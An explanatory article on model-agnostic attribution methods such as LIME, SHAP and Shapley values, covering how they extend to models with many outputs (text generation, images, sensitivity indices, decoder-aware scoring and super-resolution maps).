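# Model-agnostic attribution for models that output images and long texts

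## Attribution and the problem of many outputs

In machine learning, attribution means giving each part of a model's input a score for how much it contributed to a chosen aspect of the output. A doctor may want to know which entries in a patient's record contributed to a model's diagnosis of flu, and an editor may want to know which sentences of an article shaped an automatic summary. An attribution method is model-agnostic if it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. The user changes the input, runs the model again and compares the results, without using the weights (the learned numbers inside a neural network). One advantage of such methods, according to *Human-Interpretable Model Explainability on High-Dimensional Data* (de Mijolla, Frye and colleagues, 2020), is that they give explanations a common language across different types of model.

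The best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, were developed around models that return a single number or a probability for each of several classes. A model that writes a paragraph or produces a picture returns thousands of linked values. The methods still work on such a model, but someone must first choose which number to explain, and a different choice can give a different explanation.

### One prediction, one number

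The user starts by cutting the input into units, each of which receives one score. For text, the units are often words. For images, *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, used super-pixels, contiguous patches of similar pixels. A perturbation is a copy of the input with some units removed, masked or replaced, such as a sentence without two of its words. The target score is the single number that the attribution explains. For a classifier, it is usually the probability of one class.

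Suppose a classifier gives a film review the score 1 for "positive" if it contains both words of the phrase "not bad", and 0 otherwise. This can be written as f = x₁x₂. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, uses this function to show that attribution methods can disagree without any of them being wrong.

Leave-one-out removes one unit at a time and records the change in the target score:

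φᵢ = f(x) − f(x without unit i)

Removing either word lowers the model's output from 1 to 0, so each word gets a score of 1. The two scores add up to 2, although the words together raised the output by only 1. The opposite failure happens with redundant words. If "great" and "superb" both appear and either alone is enough for a positive verdict, each gets 0. The method needs only one run per unit plus one for the original, but it misses the effects that units have in combination.

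LIME runs the model on many perturbations and fits a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the original near this one input. With zᵢ = 1 if a perturbation keeps unit i and 0 if it does not, the surrogate is g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ, and LIME chooses the coefficients that minimise

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The weight π(z) is larger for perturbations closer to the original, and Ω penalises complicated surrogates, in practice by capping the number of units with nonzero coefficients. The surrogate's coefficients are the attribution. Keeping or removing each word in "not bad" gives four versions of the phrase. If each missing word halves a version's weight and there is no penalty, the best fit gives each word a coefficient of 2/3. If all four versions have equal weight, each coefficient is 1/2.

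LIME can show which words a real classifier relies on. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a model that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was 94% accurate on messages held back from training. LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

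The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. It is a unit's average contribution over all orders in which units can be added:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of units that leaves out i, and v(S) is the target score when only the units in S are present. The factorials give the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of S come before i. For "not bad" there are two orders. In each, the word that comes first adds nothing and the second adds 1, so each word averages 1/2, and the two scores add up to the output. With n units the exact formula needs 2ⁿ values of v, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible beyond about 20 units, so practical versions use sampling.

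One popular version turns the calculation back into a surrogate. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP and showed that LIME's regression returns Shapley values exactly if a perturbation that keeps k of the n units has the weight

(n − 1) / [ (n choose k) · k · (n − k) ]

and the surrogate has no complexity penalty. The weight is infinite for the complete and the empty input, so the surrogate must match the model there. They called the method Kernel SHAP. It keeps LIME's machinery and replaces a weighting chosen by rule of thumb.

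An attribution method must also define what it means to remove a unit. Sarpong and Commey compare the input (1, 1) first with the reference (0, 0) and then with (1, 0), where the first unit is present from the start. The second comparison gives all the credit to the second unit, which is correct but answers a different question from the first comparison.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes the whole family of methods through three choices: how to remove units, which behaviour of the model to examine, and how to condense the results into scores. Leave-one-out, LIME and the Shapley value differ mainly in the third. The choice of behaviour matters even for a classifier, where most people take the predicted class. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced *RISE*, a method that averages random masks of an image, weighting each by the resulting class probability. They applied it to a photograph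 of two birds for which the model's output was 100% for "bird" and 39% for "person". The map for "person" showed that most of the evidence for that class came from the left bird, which a map for "bird" alone could not have shown.

### Does the attribution reflect the model?

Petsiuk and colleagues also proposed two tests that have become standard. The deletion test removes pixels from the highest-ranked down and plots the class probability against the fraction removed. A good attribution makes the probability fall steeply, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. Both results depend on what replaces the missing pixels. For example, if the tester adds pixels to a plain canvas and the first region happens to be oval, the classifier may mistake it for a balloon.

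The curves are meant to measure faithfulness, which is how well an attribution reflects what changes the model's output. Plausibility is how well it matches what people expect to matter. If a classifier recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, a map that highlights the road is faithful, but it scores worse in any test that compares it with a box someone drew around the car. The newsgroup explanation was also faithful but implausible, since nobody would expect "Posting" to signal atheism. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns against confusing plausibility with faithfulness, because a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome where there are legal consequences. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest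 on different assumptions and their conclusions vary across tasks and models.

### From 48 scores to 38.5 million

The blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, by Mindful Modeler, points out that a language model is still a classifier at each step. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which has about 200,000 tokens for GPT-5. In the post's example, the question "Is this the Krusty Krab?" is eight tokens long, and the most likely next token is "No", at about 36%. LIME or Shapley values can explain that probability like any other. But a six-token reply takes six predictions, so scoring every pair of input and output tokens produces 8 × 6 = 48 scores.

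The problem is much worse for images. Suppose a 14 by 14 grid divides the input picture into 196 patches, and the model returns a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, the output holds 196,608 numbers. One score for each pair of patch and number gives 196 × 196,608, or about 38.5 million scores.

Perturbation methods can easily compute attributions for every output value, because each run returns the whole output and the same runs can be used for every value in it. Leave-one-out computes all 38.5 million attributions with 197 runs, one for the original input and one for each patch. Sampled Shapley values need more runs, but the number depends on the units and the precision the user wants, and it need not grow with the output. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017) took this approach in *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence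 models*, an early treatment of the problem. They collected one set of perturbed sentences with their outputs, then fitted a separate small regression for each output token.

Gradient methods use the gradient, which is the rate at which an output changes as each input changes. A backward pass through the network computes it for one target score at a time. According to *A Review of automatic differentiation and its efficient implementation* (2018), m outputs take m passes, each requiring up to about four times as much computation as running the model. The picture above would therefore take 196,608 passes. Differentiating in the forward direction instead takes one sweep per input variable, as *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning* (2014) explains, so it helps little when the input is also an image.

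The usual solution is to combine the outputs first. *GRAF-VLA* (2026) applies this to models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements through a series of refinement steps. It adds up the squared outputs of all the steps and makes a single backward pass on the total, which gives the same result as adding the separate passes together. This takes less computation than separate passes, but it doesn't produce a separate map for each step, and an input that raises one step's score and lowers another's by the same amount gets a gradient of zero.

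### What remains hard

That cancellation also occurs without gradients. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example from Captum, an open-source explanation library. The prompt introduces Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, and asks for his personal interests; the answer is golf, hiking and cooking. The table shows the paper's Shapley values for each interest, with two possible summaries added, both calculated from the unrounded scores.

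| Unit | Golfing | Hiking | Cooking | Sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 0.47 | −0.26 | −0.45 | −0.25 | 1.18 |
| Palm Coast | 1.08 | −0.88 | −0.27 | −0.07 | 2.23 |
| FL | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.11 | 1.32 |
| lawyer | 0.76 | −0.20 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| His | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.26 | −0.10 | 0.54 |

Palm Coast has the strongest effect on golfing and on hiking, but these effects nearly cancel out in the plain sum. "Lawyer" ranks first by the plain sum and fourth by the sum of absolute values. Both summaries are legitimate, but a reader who sees only one won't know that the other ranks the units differently. The plain sum measures how much each unit raised the likelihood of the list as a whole, and the sum of absolute values measures how much it shifted the individual items.

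Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola summarised their attributions by grouping tokens. They used regressions to link every input token to every output token, which gives a weighted graph. They then divided the graph into clusters, losing as little link strength as possible, and showed the most self-contained ones. This works for a sentence, but it is hard to imagine it working for an image with 196,608 pixel values.

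Outputs also depend on one another, because a language model predicts each token from the prompt and the generated prefix, the tokens it has already written. The procedure in Mindful Modeler's post explains "No", appends it to the prompt, and then explains the next token while keeping "No" fixed. The later token's scores therefore measure the prompt's direct effect but not its effect through "No". Suppose the reply repeated the restaurant's name, which splits into "Kr", "usty", "Kr" and "ab". Once "Kr" is in the prefix, "usty" is already likely, so the scores for "usty" understate how much the question's words influenced the name as a whole.

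Pixels have a similar problem. A patch that changes the colour of a wall shifts tens of thousands of output values together, so 38.5 million scores contain far fewer separate findings. Adding up the scores also gives a large wall more weight than a small face.

The last difficulty arises when the model generates a new output for each perturbation. The new text may have nine tokens where the old one had six, and its fourth token may have nothing to do with the old fourth token. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola handled this by checking whether each original token occurs anywhere in the new output. This is workable, though a token replaced by a synonym counts as missing, and a common word such as "the" nearly always appears. A regenerated picture can show the same dog ten pixels further left, which produces a large difference in a pixel-by-pixel comparison.

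### Access, re-scoring and regenerating

How much of this problem the user can avoid depends on their access to the model. With text-only access, the user sends a prompt and gets text back. Probability access also provides the model's probabilities for that text, and gradient access lets the user run a backward pass through the network. Methods that use only text or probabilities are model-agnostic, but gradient methods are not. With image models, the user can compute a target score directly from the ordinary output, because pixel values are already numbers.

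With probability access the user can re-score. The original response stays fixed, and the model computes how probable that response is under a perturbed input. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, average over its ℓ tokens:

score(x) = (1/ℓ) · Σ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

Here y is the original response, x is the perturbed input, and the sum runs over the positions t. Captum adds the log probabilities without dividing by ℓ, but this doesn't change the ranking of units because ℓ is fixed. Since the response is already written, a transformer (the standard design for language models) can score all its tokens in one run, and the token positions can't become misaligned.

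With text-only access, the user has to regenerate the output from the perturbed input and compare it with the original. The comparison needs a scalarizer, a function that turns a whole output into a target score. Regenerating shows what the model would produce, whereas re-scoring may show only a modest drop in the original output's probability even when the model would have switched to another answer. But regenerated text can also change for reasons unrelated to the perturbation, because many systems choose tokens partly at random. A careful user would regenerate from the unperturbed input a few times to measure this variation.

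The provider often decides which outputs are available for attribution. In Mindful Modeler's survey of closed models, GPT-5 and Claude returned no log probabilities, while GPT-4 and Gemini returned them only for the most likely tokens.

### Three responses

Faced with many outputs, a user can keep a map for every output value, pick out one part of the output, or score the output as a whole. (A map here is one full set of scores for the input units.)

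| Response | Scores in the two examples | Main cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One map per output value | 48 for the text, 38.5 million for the image | Someone still has to summarise them | The table of interests from Miglani and colleagues |
| One map for a chosen part of the output | 8 or 196 for each part | Effects on the rest of the output stay out of sight | One detected object in a photograph |
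| One map for a score of the whole output | 8 or 196 | Opposite effects can cancel, and the result depends on the score | The averaged log probability of Monteiro Paes and colleagues |

Attribution can explain one chosen part of a model's output. An object detector, for example, returns a list of labeled boxes, and *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) explains one detection at a time. The target score is the similarity between that detection and the model's detections in a masked copy of the image, so the method doesn't need to match the other boxes from the original image.

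*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) formally defines attribution for a whole output. An attribution method takes the model, the input, its sources (the units) and the generated sequence, and returns one number per source for its influence on the sequence. What counts as influence depends on the method, so a target score must still be chosen.

Shapley values are linear, so when the score for the whole output is the sum of the scores for its individual values, the whole-output map is the sum of the per-value maps. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used this to compare their method with PartitionSHAP, a tool in the SHAP library that produces one map per output token. They added the token maps to get the map for the summed log probability. Leave-one-out is also linear. LIME is linear if it uses the same perturbations and units for every output, but not if it selects a different small set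 of units for each one. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) proves that the Shapley axioms require a separate attribution for each output.

A similarity between two texts is not a sum over tokens, so adding token attribution maps will not reproduce its attribution. But a user who has saved the outputs of the perturbed runs can compute the attribution for this similarity, or for any other score that depends only on those outputs, without running the model again.

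## What the Shapley axioms allow when a model has many outputs

The main argument for Shapley values is that no other scores satisfy four simple conditions, the Shapley axioms. Shapley proved this in 1953 for games with a single payoff, which corresponds to a model with one output. For models that return a picture, a theorem by Biccari and colleagues shows that a method that keeps all four axioms cannot, for example, share credit among pixels that tend to change together.

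### The axioms for a whole output

Suppose a model returns m numbers. The value v(S) of a set of units is then a vector, a list of m numbers. It holds the model's output when only the units in S are present, minus its output when none are. Each unit's attribution φᵢ is also a vector, with one score for each output. The axioms carry over almost word for word:

- Efficiency: the units' vectors add up to v for the complete input, so the scores account for the full change in every output.
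- Symmetry: two units get the same vector if adding either one to any set of other units has the same effect.
- Dummy: a unit that never changes any output gets a vector of zeros.
- Additivity: if v = αv₁ + βv₂ for two games v₁ and v₂, then φ(v) = αφ(v₁) + βφ(v₂).

The Shapley axioms don't obviously prevent a method from mixing the scores for different outputs. For example, symmetry and dummy would still hold if a method moved part of every unit's score from one output pixel to its neighbour.

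### Why the outputs separate

The proof starts by splitting the output into its coordinates. A change to a two-pixel picture is the sum of a change to the first pixel alone and a change to the second pixel alone. By additivity, the attribution for the whole picture is the sum of the attributions for these two parts. The remaining step is to show that the attribution for the first part is zero at the second pixel.

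For this step Biccari and colleagues use very simple games known as unanimity games. Pick a set T of units, and let pixel k rise by 1 if all of T are present and stay at 0 otherwise. (The "not bad" classifier was a game of this kind, with both words in T.) A unit outside T never makes a difference, so by the dummy axiom it gets zeros. The units in T are interchangeable, so by symmetry they all get the same vector a. By efficiency, |T| copies of a must add up to the total change, which is 1 for pixel k and 0 for every other pixel. Therefore

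a = eₖ / |T|

where eₖ has a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere. Nothing has leaked into another pixel.

Every game with a single output is a weighted sum of unanimity games, so additivity extends this result to any game that affects only pixel k. Summing these games over all pixels gives the theorem that a unit's score for pixel k is the ordinary Shapley value computed from that pixel alone.

Any rule that couples the outputs must therefore violate an axiom. For example, smoothing the scores across neighbouring pixels violates efficiency, because the scores no longer add up to the change in each pixel.

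Additivity is the other axiom likely to fail. Suppose an instruction has two words and a picture has two pixels. Word A changes the pixels by (4, −4), word B changes them by (1, 0), and the effects add to (5, −4). The Shapley vectors are then (4, −4) and (1, 0). Another rule could divide the total change in proportion to the lengths of these vectors, which are 5.66 and 1. A would get 85% of the total, about (4.25, −3.40), and B would get about (0.75, −0.60). This rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry and dummy, but not additivity, because applying it to each pixel separately would give a different result. It also attributes some of the second pixel's darkening to B, which has no effect on that pixel.

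### What the theorem leaves open

Biccari and colleagues describe their result as conditional on efficiency and additivity applying to the whole output vector. They accept that someone may prefer to relax these axioms or to state preferences among the outputs. Much of the result comes from that choice of axioms, and the proof is short. The result is useful in practice because it tells users that a joint explanation requires giving something up, such as one of these axioms.

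The most common way to pay is to turn the output into one number first. Shapley values for that number satisfy all four axioms, but they divide up the number and not the picture. The example with two words shows how much this can matter:

| Target score | A alone | B alone | Both | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the pixel changes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
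| Squared length of the change | 32 | 1 | 41 | 36 | 5 |

The sum gives A a score of 0 because its two effects cancel, although A made by far the larger change. The squared length ranks A first but loses direction, so the scores don't show whether a word brightened or darkened a pixel. It also creates an interaction that the output did not have. The words' effects on the pixels add, but the squared length for both words together is 41, not 32 + 1 = 33. The Shapley value splits the extra 8 equally between the words.

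When the effects add, a word's Shapley value for the squared length is the dot product of its effect with the total change, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For B this is 1 × 5 + 0 × (−4) = 5. This value can be misleading. If B changed the pixels by (−4, 0), it would undo A's effect on the first pixel. The total change would be (0, −4), and B would score 0 even though it altered the picture.

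A user can also compute the Shapley vectors first and then take their lengths. Here the two lengths are 5.66 and 1, which gives a sensible ranking with no artificial interaction. However, the lengths don't satisfy efficiency, because they add up to 6.66 while the total change has length 6.40. This method is probably better for someone who only wants to know which word changed the picture most.

The theorem also allows a model to compute its outputs jointly. Biccari and colleagues trained one network to predict age, a metabolic risk score and sex from blood and clinical measurements in 15,931 records, and compared it with three networks that each predicted one of these. Training took 89 seconds for the joint network and 249 for the three separate ones. The joint network explained slightly less of the variance in age, 62% against 65%. Joint training did little to change the explanation of each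 output, at least for this dataset, with rank correlations between the feature rankings of 0.95 for age, 0.90 for the risk score and 0.86 for sex. It remains an open question whether some other set of axioms could capture dependence between outputs.

### An older answer from sensitivity analysis

Engineers who run simulations have long faced a similar problem. Sensitivity analysis measures how uncertainty about a simulation's inputs affects its output. The inputs vary independently over chosen ranges, and the Sobol index of input i is the share of the output's variance that this input explains by itself:

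Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Here E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average output for a given value of Xᵢ.

With several outputs, the variance becomes a covariance matrix. Its diagonal holds the variance of each output, and the other entries record how pairs of outputs vary together. There is no single natural way to divide one matrix by another. Gamboa, Janon and colleagues (2013), in *Sensitivity indices for multivariate outputs*, divide their traces instead, where a trace is the sum of the diagonal entries:

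Sᵢ = Tr(Cᵢ) / Tr(Σ)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the output, and Cᵢ is the covariance matrix of E[Y | Xᵢ]. The index adds up the variance that input i explains in each output and divides it by the total variance of all the outputs. It does not use the covariances between outputs.

One could also insert a matrix of weights M and use Tr(MCᵢ) / Tr(MΣ). Gamboa and colleagues single out the identity matrix, which weights all outputs equally, because they want the index to stay the same under rotations and reflections of the output space. For example, the causes of a position should not depend on the axes used to measure it. They first show that M can be taken as diagonal, then consider a model that returns its two inputs, each with variance 1, unchanged. With weights λ₁ and λ₂, the first input's index is λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂). Swapping the two outputs, which is a reflection, changes this to λ₂ / (λ₁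 + λ₂), so the index stays the same only if the weights are equal.

This argument singles out one index only among those of that form. Gamboa, Janon and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity analysis for multidimensional and functional outputs*, construct another index with the same invariance, Tr(Σ⁻¹Cᵢ) / k for k outputs. They prefer the ratio of traces because it doesn't require estimating an inverse covariance matrix, and because the alternative gives unhelpful rankings in one of their examples.

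The alternative index has an advantage when outputs have different units. Suppose the outputs are aX₁ and X₂, where both inputs have variance 1. The ratio of traces gives the first input a² / (a² + 1), which is one half at a = 1. Switching the first output from metres to centimetres changes a to 100 and raises this index to 0.9999, while the alternative stays at one half. Equal weighting therefore makes sense for the pixels of one image, but less so for a list that mixes temperatures and pressures.

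The longer paper also shows why the squared length is a poor substitute. In one example, the output is a point at a random distance between 0 and 10 from the origin, in a random direction within a quarter circle. Distance explains about 52% of the variance in each coordinate and direction about 36%. The squared length of the output is the squared distance, so analyzing it would show no influence from direction.

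Another example is a mass on a spring, with its position recorded at 800 moments over 40 seconds. The inputs are the mass, the damping, the spring's stiffness and its initial stretch. Separate indices for the 800 positions oscillate so quickly that the ranking of the inputs keeps changing. The combined index is 0.21 for stiffness, 0.08 for mass, 0.06 for initial stretch and 0.002 for damping. These add up to about 0.35, so roughly two thirds of the variance comes from inputs acting in combination.

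Gamboa and colleagues estimate the indices without access to the simulation's internals. They run the simulation twice with the same value for input i and new values for all the other inputs, and repeat this many times. The more closely the paired outputs vary together, the larger the index for input i. The same approach works when the output is a continuous curve.

Suppose each of the two words above is present half the time, independently of the other. The ratio of traces then gives A 32/33 of the variance, or 97%, and B the remaining 3%. The artificial interaction disappears because independence makes the cross terms average to zero.

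### From variance to similarity

For outputs such as graphs, variance is not the obvious measure. Da Veiga (2021), in *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects*, replaces it with a kernel, a function k(y, y′) that measures how similar two outputs are and meets certain mathematical conditions. One of his indices can be written as

Sᵢ = ( E k(Y, Yⁱ) − E k(Y, Y′) ) / ( E k(Y, Y) − E k(Y, Y′) )

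Y and Yⁱ come from two runs that share the value of input i and nothing else, while Y′ comes from an unrelated run. The numerator is the extra similarity from sharing input i. The denominator is the extra similarity when the outputs are identical.

If the kernel multiplies two numbers, the formula gives the ordinary Sobol index, and if it takes the dot product of two vectors, the formula gives the ratio of traces. Other kernels can detect changes in more than the output's average. Suppose the output is X₁X₂ and both inputs average zero. Changing X₁ alters the spread of the output but not its average, so the Sobol index of X₁ is 0, but a suitable kernel would detect the change in spread. Da Veiga also suggests kernels for the shapes of curves, for images, for graphs, and for simulations that output a probability distribution. The user must still choose the kernel, which, like any target score,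 determines which changes count.

If the inputs are independent, the effects of single inputs and of their combinations add up to 1. For dependent inputs, Da Veiga uses the kernel measure as v(S) in the Shapley formula. The resulting attributions depend on the outputs jointly and satisfy the Shapley axioms. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because v(S) is a single number here. Despite the similar name, the method is unrelated to Kernel SHAP, which explains one prediction.

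All these indices describe a range of inputs. They can show that stiffness matters most across the springs in the study, but not why one spring was where it was after 12 seconds. To apply them to one prediction, a user must treat the perturbations of a single input as the range, as in the two-word calculation.

### When the output is not yet the prediction

So far we have taken the output vector as given. But as Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026) point out in *Attribution Through the Decoder*, a network's raw numbers are sometimes only a step towards its prediction. For example, a network might estimate the time of day from a photograph. The times 23:50 and 00:10 are 20 minutes apart on the clock but almost 24 hours apart as plain numbers, so designers often have the network return the sine and cosine of an angle instead. These give the position of the tip of a hand on a 24-hour clock. A fixed formula,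 the decoder, then computes the time from the hand's direction, regardless of its length.

Suppose the raw output is (0.4, 0.4), which the decoder reads as 3:00. A common target score is the sum of the raw outputs, here 0.8. If a patch of the photograph changes the output to (0.8, 0.8), the sum doubles but the time is still 3:00. If another patch changes it to (0.48, 0.32), the sum stays the same but the time moves to about 3:45. Attribution based on the sum would credit the first patch and not the second, even though only the second changed the predicted time.

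Scoring each raw coordinate separately, as the Shapley axioms require, does not solve this. Suppose input a turns the hand from midnight to 6:00 and input b doubles its length. In (sine, cosine) form, the output is (0, 1) with neither input, (1, 0) with a, (0, 2) with b and (2, 0) with both. The Shapley vector of b is (0.5, 0.5). At the final position, its cosine part looks like a push back towards midnight, although b never moves the hand. If the target score is the decoded time, b gets 0. Bin Zaqy and Bent prove a similar result for Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one. The axioms apply to any vector the user supplies, and the raw vector is the wrong choice here.

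Their own solution is to take gradients through the decoder. For small changes Δs and Δc in the sine output s and cosine output c, the change in the angle is

Δθ ≈ (c·Δs − s·Δc) / (s² + c²)

This quantity is zero when a change only lengthens the output vector. The paper also gives a good reason for ignoring length. Multiplying a network's raw output by a positive factor that varies with the input leaves every prediction the same but can change the gradients of the raw outputs, so two networks that always make the same predictions could receive different explanations.

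Even if the user ignores length, a single fixed score can miss small changes in the output's direction. Any smooth score on a circle or sphere has a highest and a lowest point, where a small turn in any direction leaves the score unchanged to first order. For the sum of sine and cosine on a 24-hour clock, these points are 3:00 and 15:00.

### A picture with a half that cannot matter

To test this, Bin Zaqy and Bent built images for which the correct attribution is partly known. The left half encodes a direction, and the contrast of a striped pattern in the right half encodes only the length of the output vector. Separate branches of the network process the two halves, so the right half cannot affect the decoded prediction, and any attribution to it is a mistake.

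They used Grad-CAM, which builds a heat map from a network's internal features and their gradients. When it weighted features by their effect on the raw outputs, it put half of the attribution on the irrelevant side for directions on a circle and 72% for directions in three dimensions, though the three-dimensional test used only 30 images. When the gradients were taken through the decoder, at least 99.9% of the attribution fell on the relevant side in every version of the task. A variant of LIME that needs only the network's raw outputs fits one surrogate to each output and combines the coefficients according to the predicted direction. It put between 5% and 18% of the attribution on the irrelevant side.

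The strict separation of the two halves makes this close to a worst case. A second experiment mixed features from the left half into the branch that computes the length, while the right half still could not affect the direction. As the share of mixed features rose from 0 to 90%, the advantage of going through the decoder fell from 63 to 40 percentage points. Ordinary networks share features throughout, so the problem is probably smaller in them.

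### Time of day and gaze

Nobody knows which pixels matter in real photographs, so Bin Zaqy and Bent used the deletion test, blacking out pixels and measuring how far the decoded prediction moved. They tested time-of-day predictions using four networks and 767 pictures of plants. The table shows the average movement in hours over nine deletion levels, from 10% to 90% of the pixels, where higher values are better.

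| Method | Access | ResNet18 | ResNet50 | EfficientNetV2-S | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on the sum of raw outputs | Internals | 2.10 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 1.10 |
| Grad-CAM through the decoder | Internals | 1.58 | 1.32 | 1.94 | 0.73 |
| LIME on the angle as a plain number | Outputs | 2.00 | 2.23 | 2.45 | 4.02 |
| LIME on sine and cosine | Outputs | 2.32 | 2.36 | 2.68 | 4.78 |
| Occlusion, scored by distance around the clock | Outputs | 6.86 | 7.62 | 6.86 | 8.11 |

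Going through the decoder helped Grad-CAM on two networks and hurt it on the other two. Treating time as circular helped LIME slightly on all four. Occlusion, which slides a black patch over the picture and records how far the predicted time moves, did far better than either. It needs no gradients, and its target score comes directly from the decoded prediction, but it took 729 runs per picture. The test also favours occlusion, since occlusion and deletion both black out pixels.

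Like the squared length, distance around the clock doesn't show whether a patch made the predicted time earlier or later. Methods that keep the sign did not reliably get it right. For one ResNet18, removing a pixel moved the predicted time in the direction Grad-CAM's sign implied in 66% of cases. After retraining, this fell to 49%, about the same as chance.

The results of the deletion test also contradicted the theory. On 100 of the plant pictures, blacking out the areas Grad-CAM highlighted moved the prediction by 2.95 hours when its target was the cosine output alone, but by only about 1.65 hours with the two targets that ignore the length of the hand. Bin Zaqy and Bent don't conclude that the test is wrong. A gradient describes small changes, and blacking out a tenth of a picture is a large one.

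The results for gaze were clearer. The network predicts the direction a person is looking, and the researchers trained it five times and tested it on 2,996 images of one participant. Removing the 10% of pixels ranked highest moved the predicted gaze by 6.50° when Grad-CAM went through the decoder, 44% further than the 4.52° when it used the sum of the outputs. The advantage lasted until about half the pixels were removed. This network already fixes the length of its output at 1, so length cannot explain the difference. The sum loses information because it responds to movement in only one direction. Occlusion again did better in the one network where they tried it, moving the gaze by 9.53° when 10% of pixels were removed, against 5.86° for Grad-CAM through the decoder.

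A test on object orientation separates the two problems most clearly. The network returned six numbers, which the decoder turned into a rotation. Summing the raw numbers gave an average movement of 48.9° under deletion. Summing the entries of the decoded rotation matrix, which ignores what the decoder discards, gave 49.2°. Keeping a separate map for each of the three directions of rotation and combining them only at the end gave 63.0°.

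## Images computed from images: super-resolution and segmentation

People who look at a restored photograph or a segmented street scene usually have a question about one region, such as a window with the wrong pattern or a cow that the model labeled as a horse. They can choose that region of the output as the target and compute a single attribution map for it. But the output lines up with the input, so the pixels that matter most for a window are almost always the pixels of that same window. This result is correct, but it is obvious without an attribution method. Methods for image models avoid this result in different ways, and the choice of method affects what the maps mean.

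### Edges instead of brightness

Super-resolution enlarges a small image and fills in plausible detail. A fourfold network, for example, turns 64 by 64 pixels into 256 by 256. *Interpreting Super-Resolution Networks with Local Attribution Maps* (Gu and Dong, 2020) introduces LAM, an attribution method for these networks.

The obvious target score is the brightness of the chosen patch. Gu and Dong rejected it because the brightness of an output pixel closely follows the brightness of the input at the same place, which therefore dominates the attribution. Suppose that adding 10 to every input pixel adds 10 to every output pixel. The patch gets brighter, but its edges are exactly as sharp as before, and edges are what super-resolution is for. LAM therefore uses a detector that adds up how sharply brightness changes from pixel to pixel within the patch:

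D(F(I)) = Σ ∇ᵢⱼ F(I)

Here I is the input image, F is the network, ∇ᵢⱼ is the local change in brightness at position (i, j), and the sum runs over a 16-by-16 patch of output pixels. The target score is now the amount of edge and texture in the patch.

LAM then adapts Integrated Gradients. The usual reference input, or baseline, for that method is a black image, and the usual path brightens it evenly until it becomes the real one. This brings brightness back in, because a half-bright photograph has all the edges of the original, only fainter. LAM starts from a blurred copy of the input instead and sharpens it step by step. If γ(α) is the image at stage α, from 0 for fully blurred to 1 for the original, pixel i gets the score

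LAMᵢ = ∫₀¹ [ ∂D(F(γ(α))) / ∂γ(α)ᵢ ] · [ ∂γ(α)ᵢ / ∂α ] dα

To score a pixel, the method multiplies the effect of a small change in that pixel on the detector by how fast the pixel is changing at each stage of the sharpening, then sums the products over all stages. The scores of all the pixels add up to the difference between the detector's values for the sharp input and for the blurred one. A plain gradient at the original image would take less computation, but the detector hardly responds to small changes there, even in pixels that matter. Most of the rise in the detector's value happens over a short stretch of the sharpening.

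By using a blurred baseline, LAM in effect assumes that detail in the output comes from detail in the input. Pixels in the middle of a clear sky look the same before and after blurring, so their second factor is zero, which makes their score zero however the network uses them. LAM also needs gradients, so it is not model-agnostic.

### How much of the input the networks use

Gu and Dong applied LAM to 150 difficult images on which super-resolution networks disagreed. They used a diffusion index, 100 · (1 − G), to measure how widely each map spread, where G is the Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality) of the absolute scores. If 5% of the pixels share all the attribution equally and the rest get nothing, the index is 5.

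The table shows some of the networks. The second column gives the area of the input that can affect one output pixel. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, measures in decibels how close the result is to the true high-resolution image, and higher is better.

| Network | Input area within reach | Diffusion index | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSRCNN | 17 × 17 | 0.8 | 20.30 |
| EDSR | 75 × 75 | 3.0 | 20.96 |
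| RRDBNet | 703 × 703 | 13.4 | 20.96 |
| RNAN | Whole image | 13.2 | 21.91 |
| RCAN | Whole image | 16.6 | 22.20 |
| SAN | Whole image | 18.6 | 22.55 |

Across 48 networks, the correlation between PSNR and the logarithm of the index was above 0.8, though 30 of the 48 were larger and smaller versions of just two designs. But RRDBNet has the same PSNR as EDSR despite an index more than four times as high, and in some pictures SAN drew on a wide area and still produced the wrong texture. The maps spread widely over stripes and grids, such as the windows of a skyscraper, but stayed narrow for people and animals.

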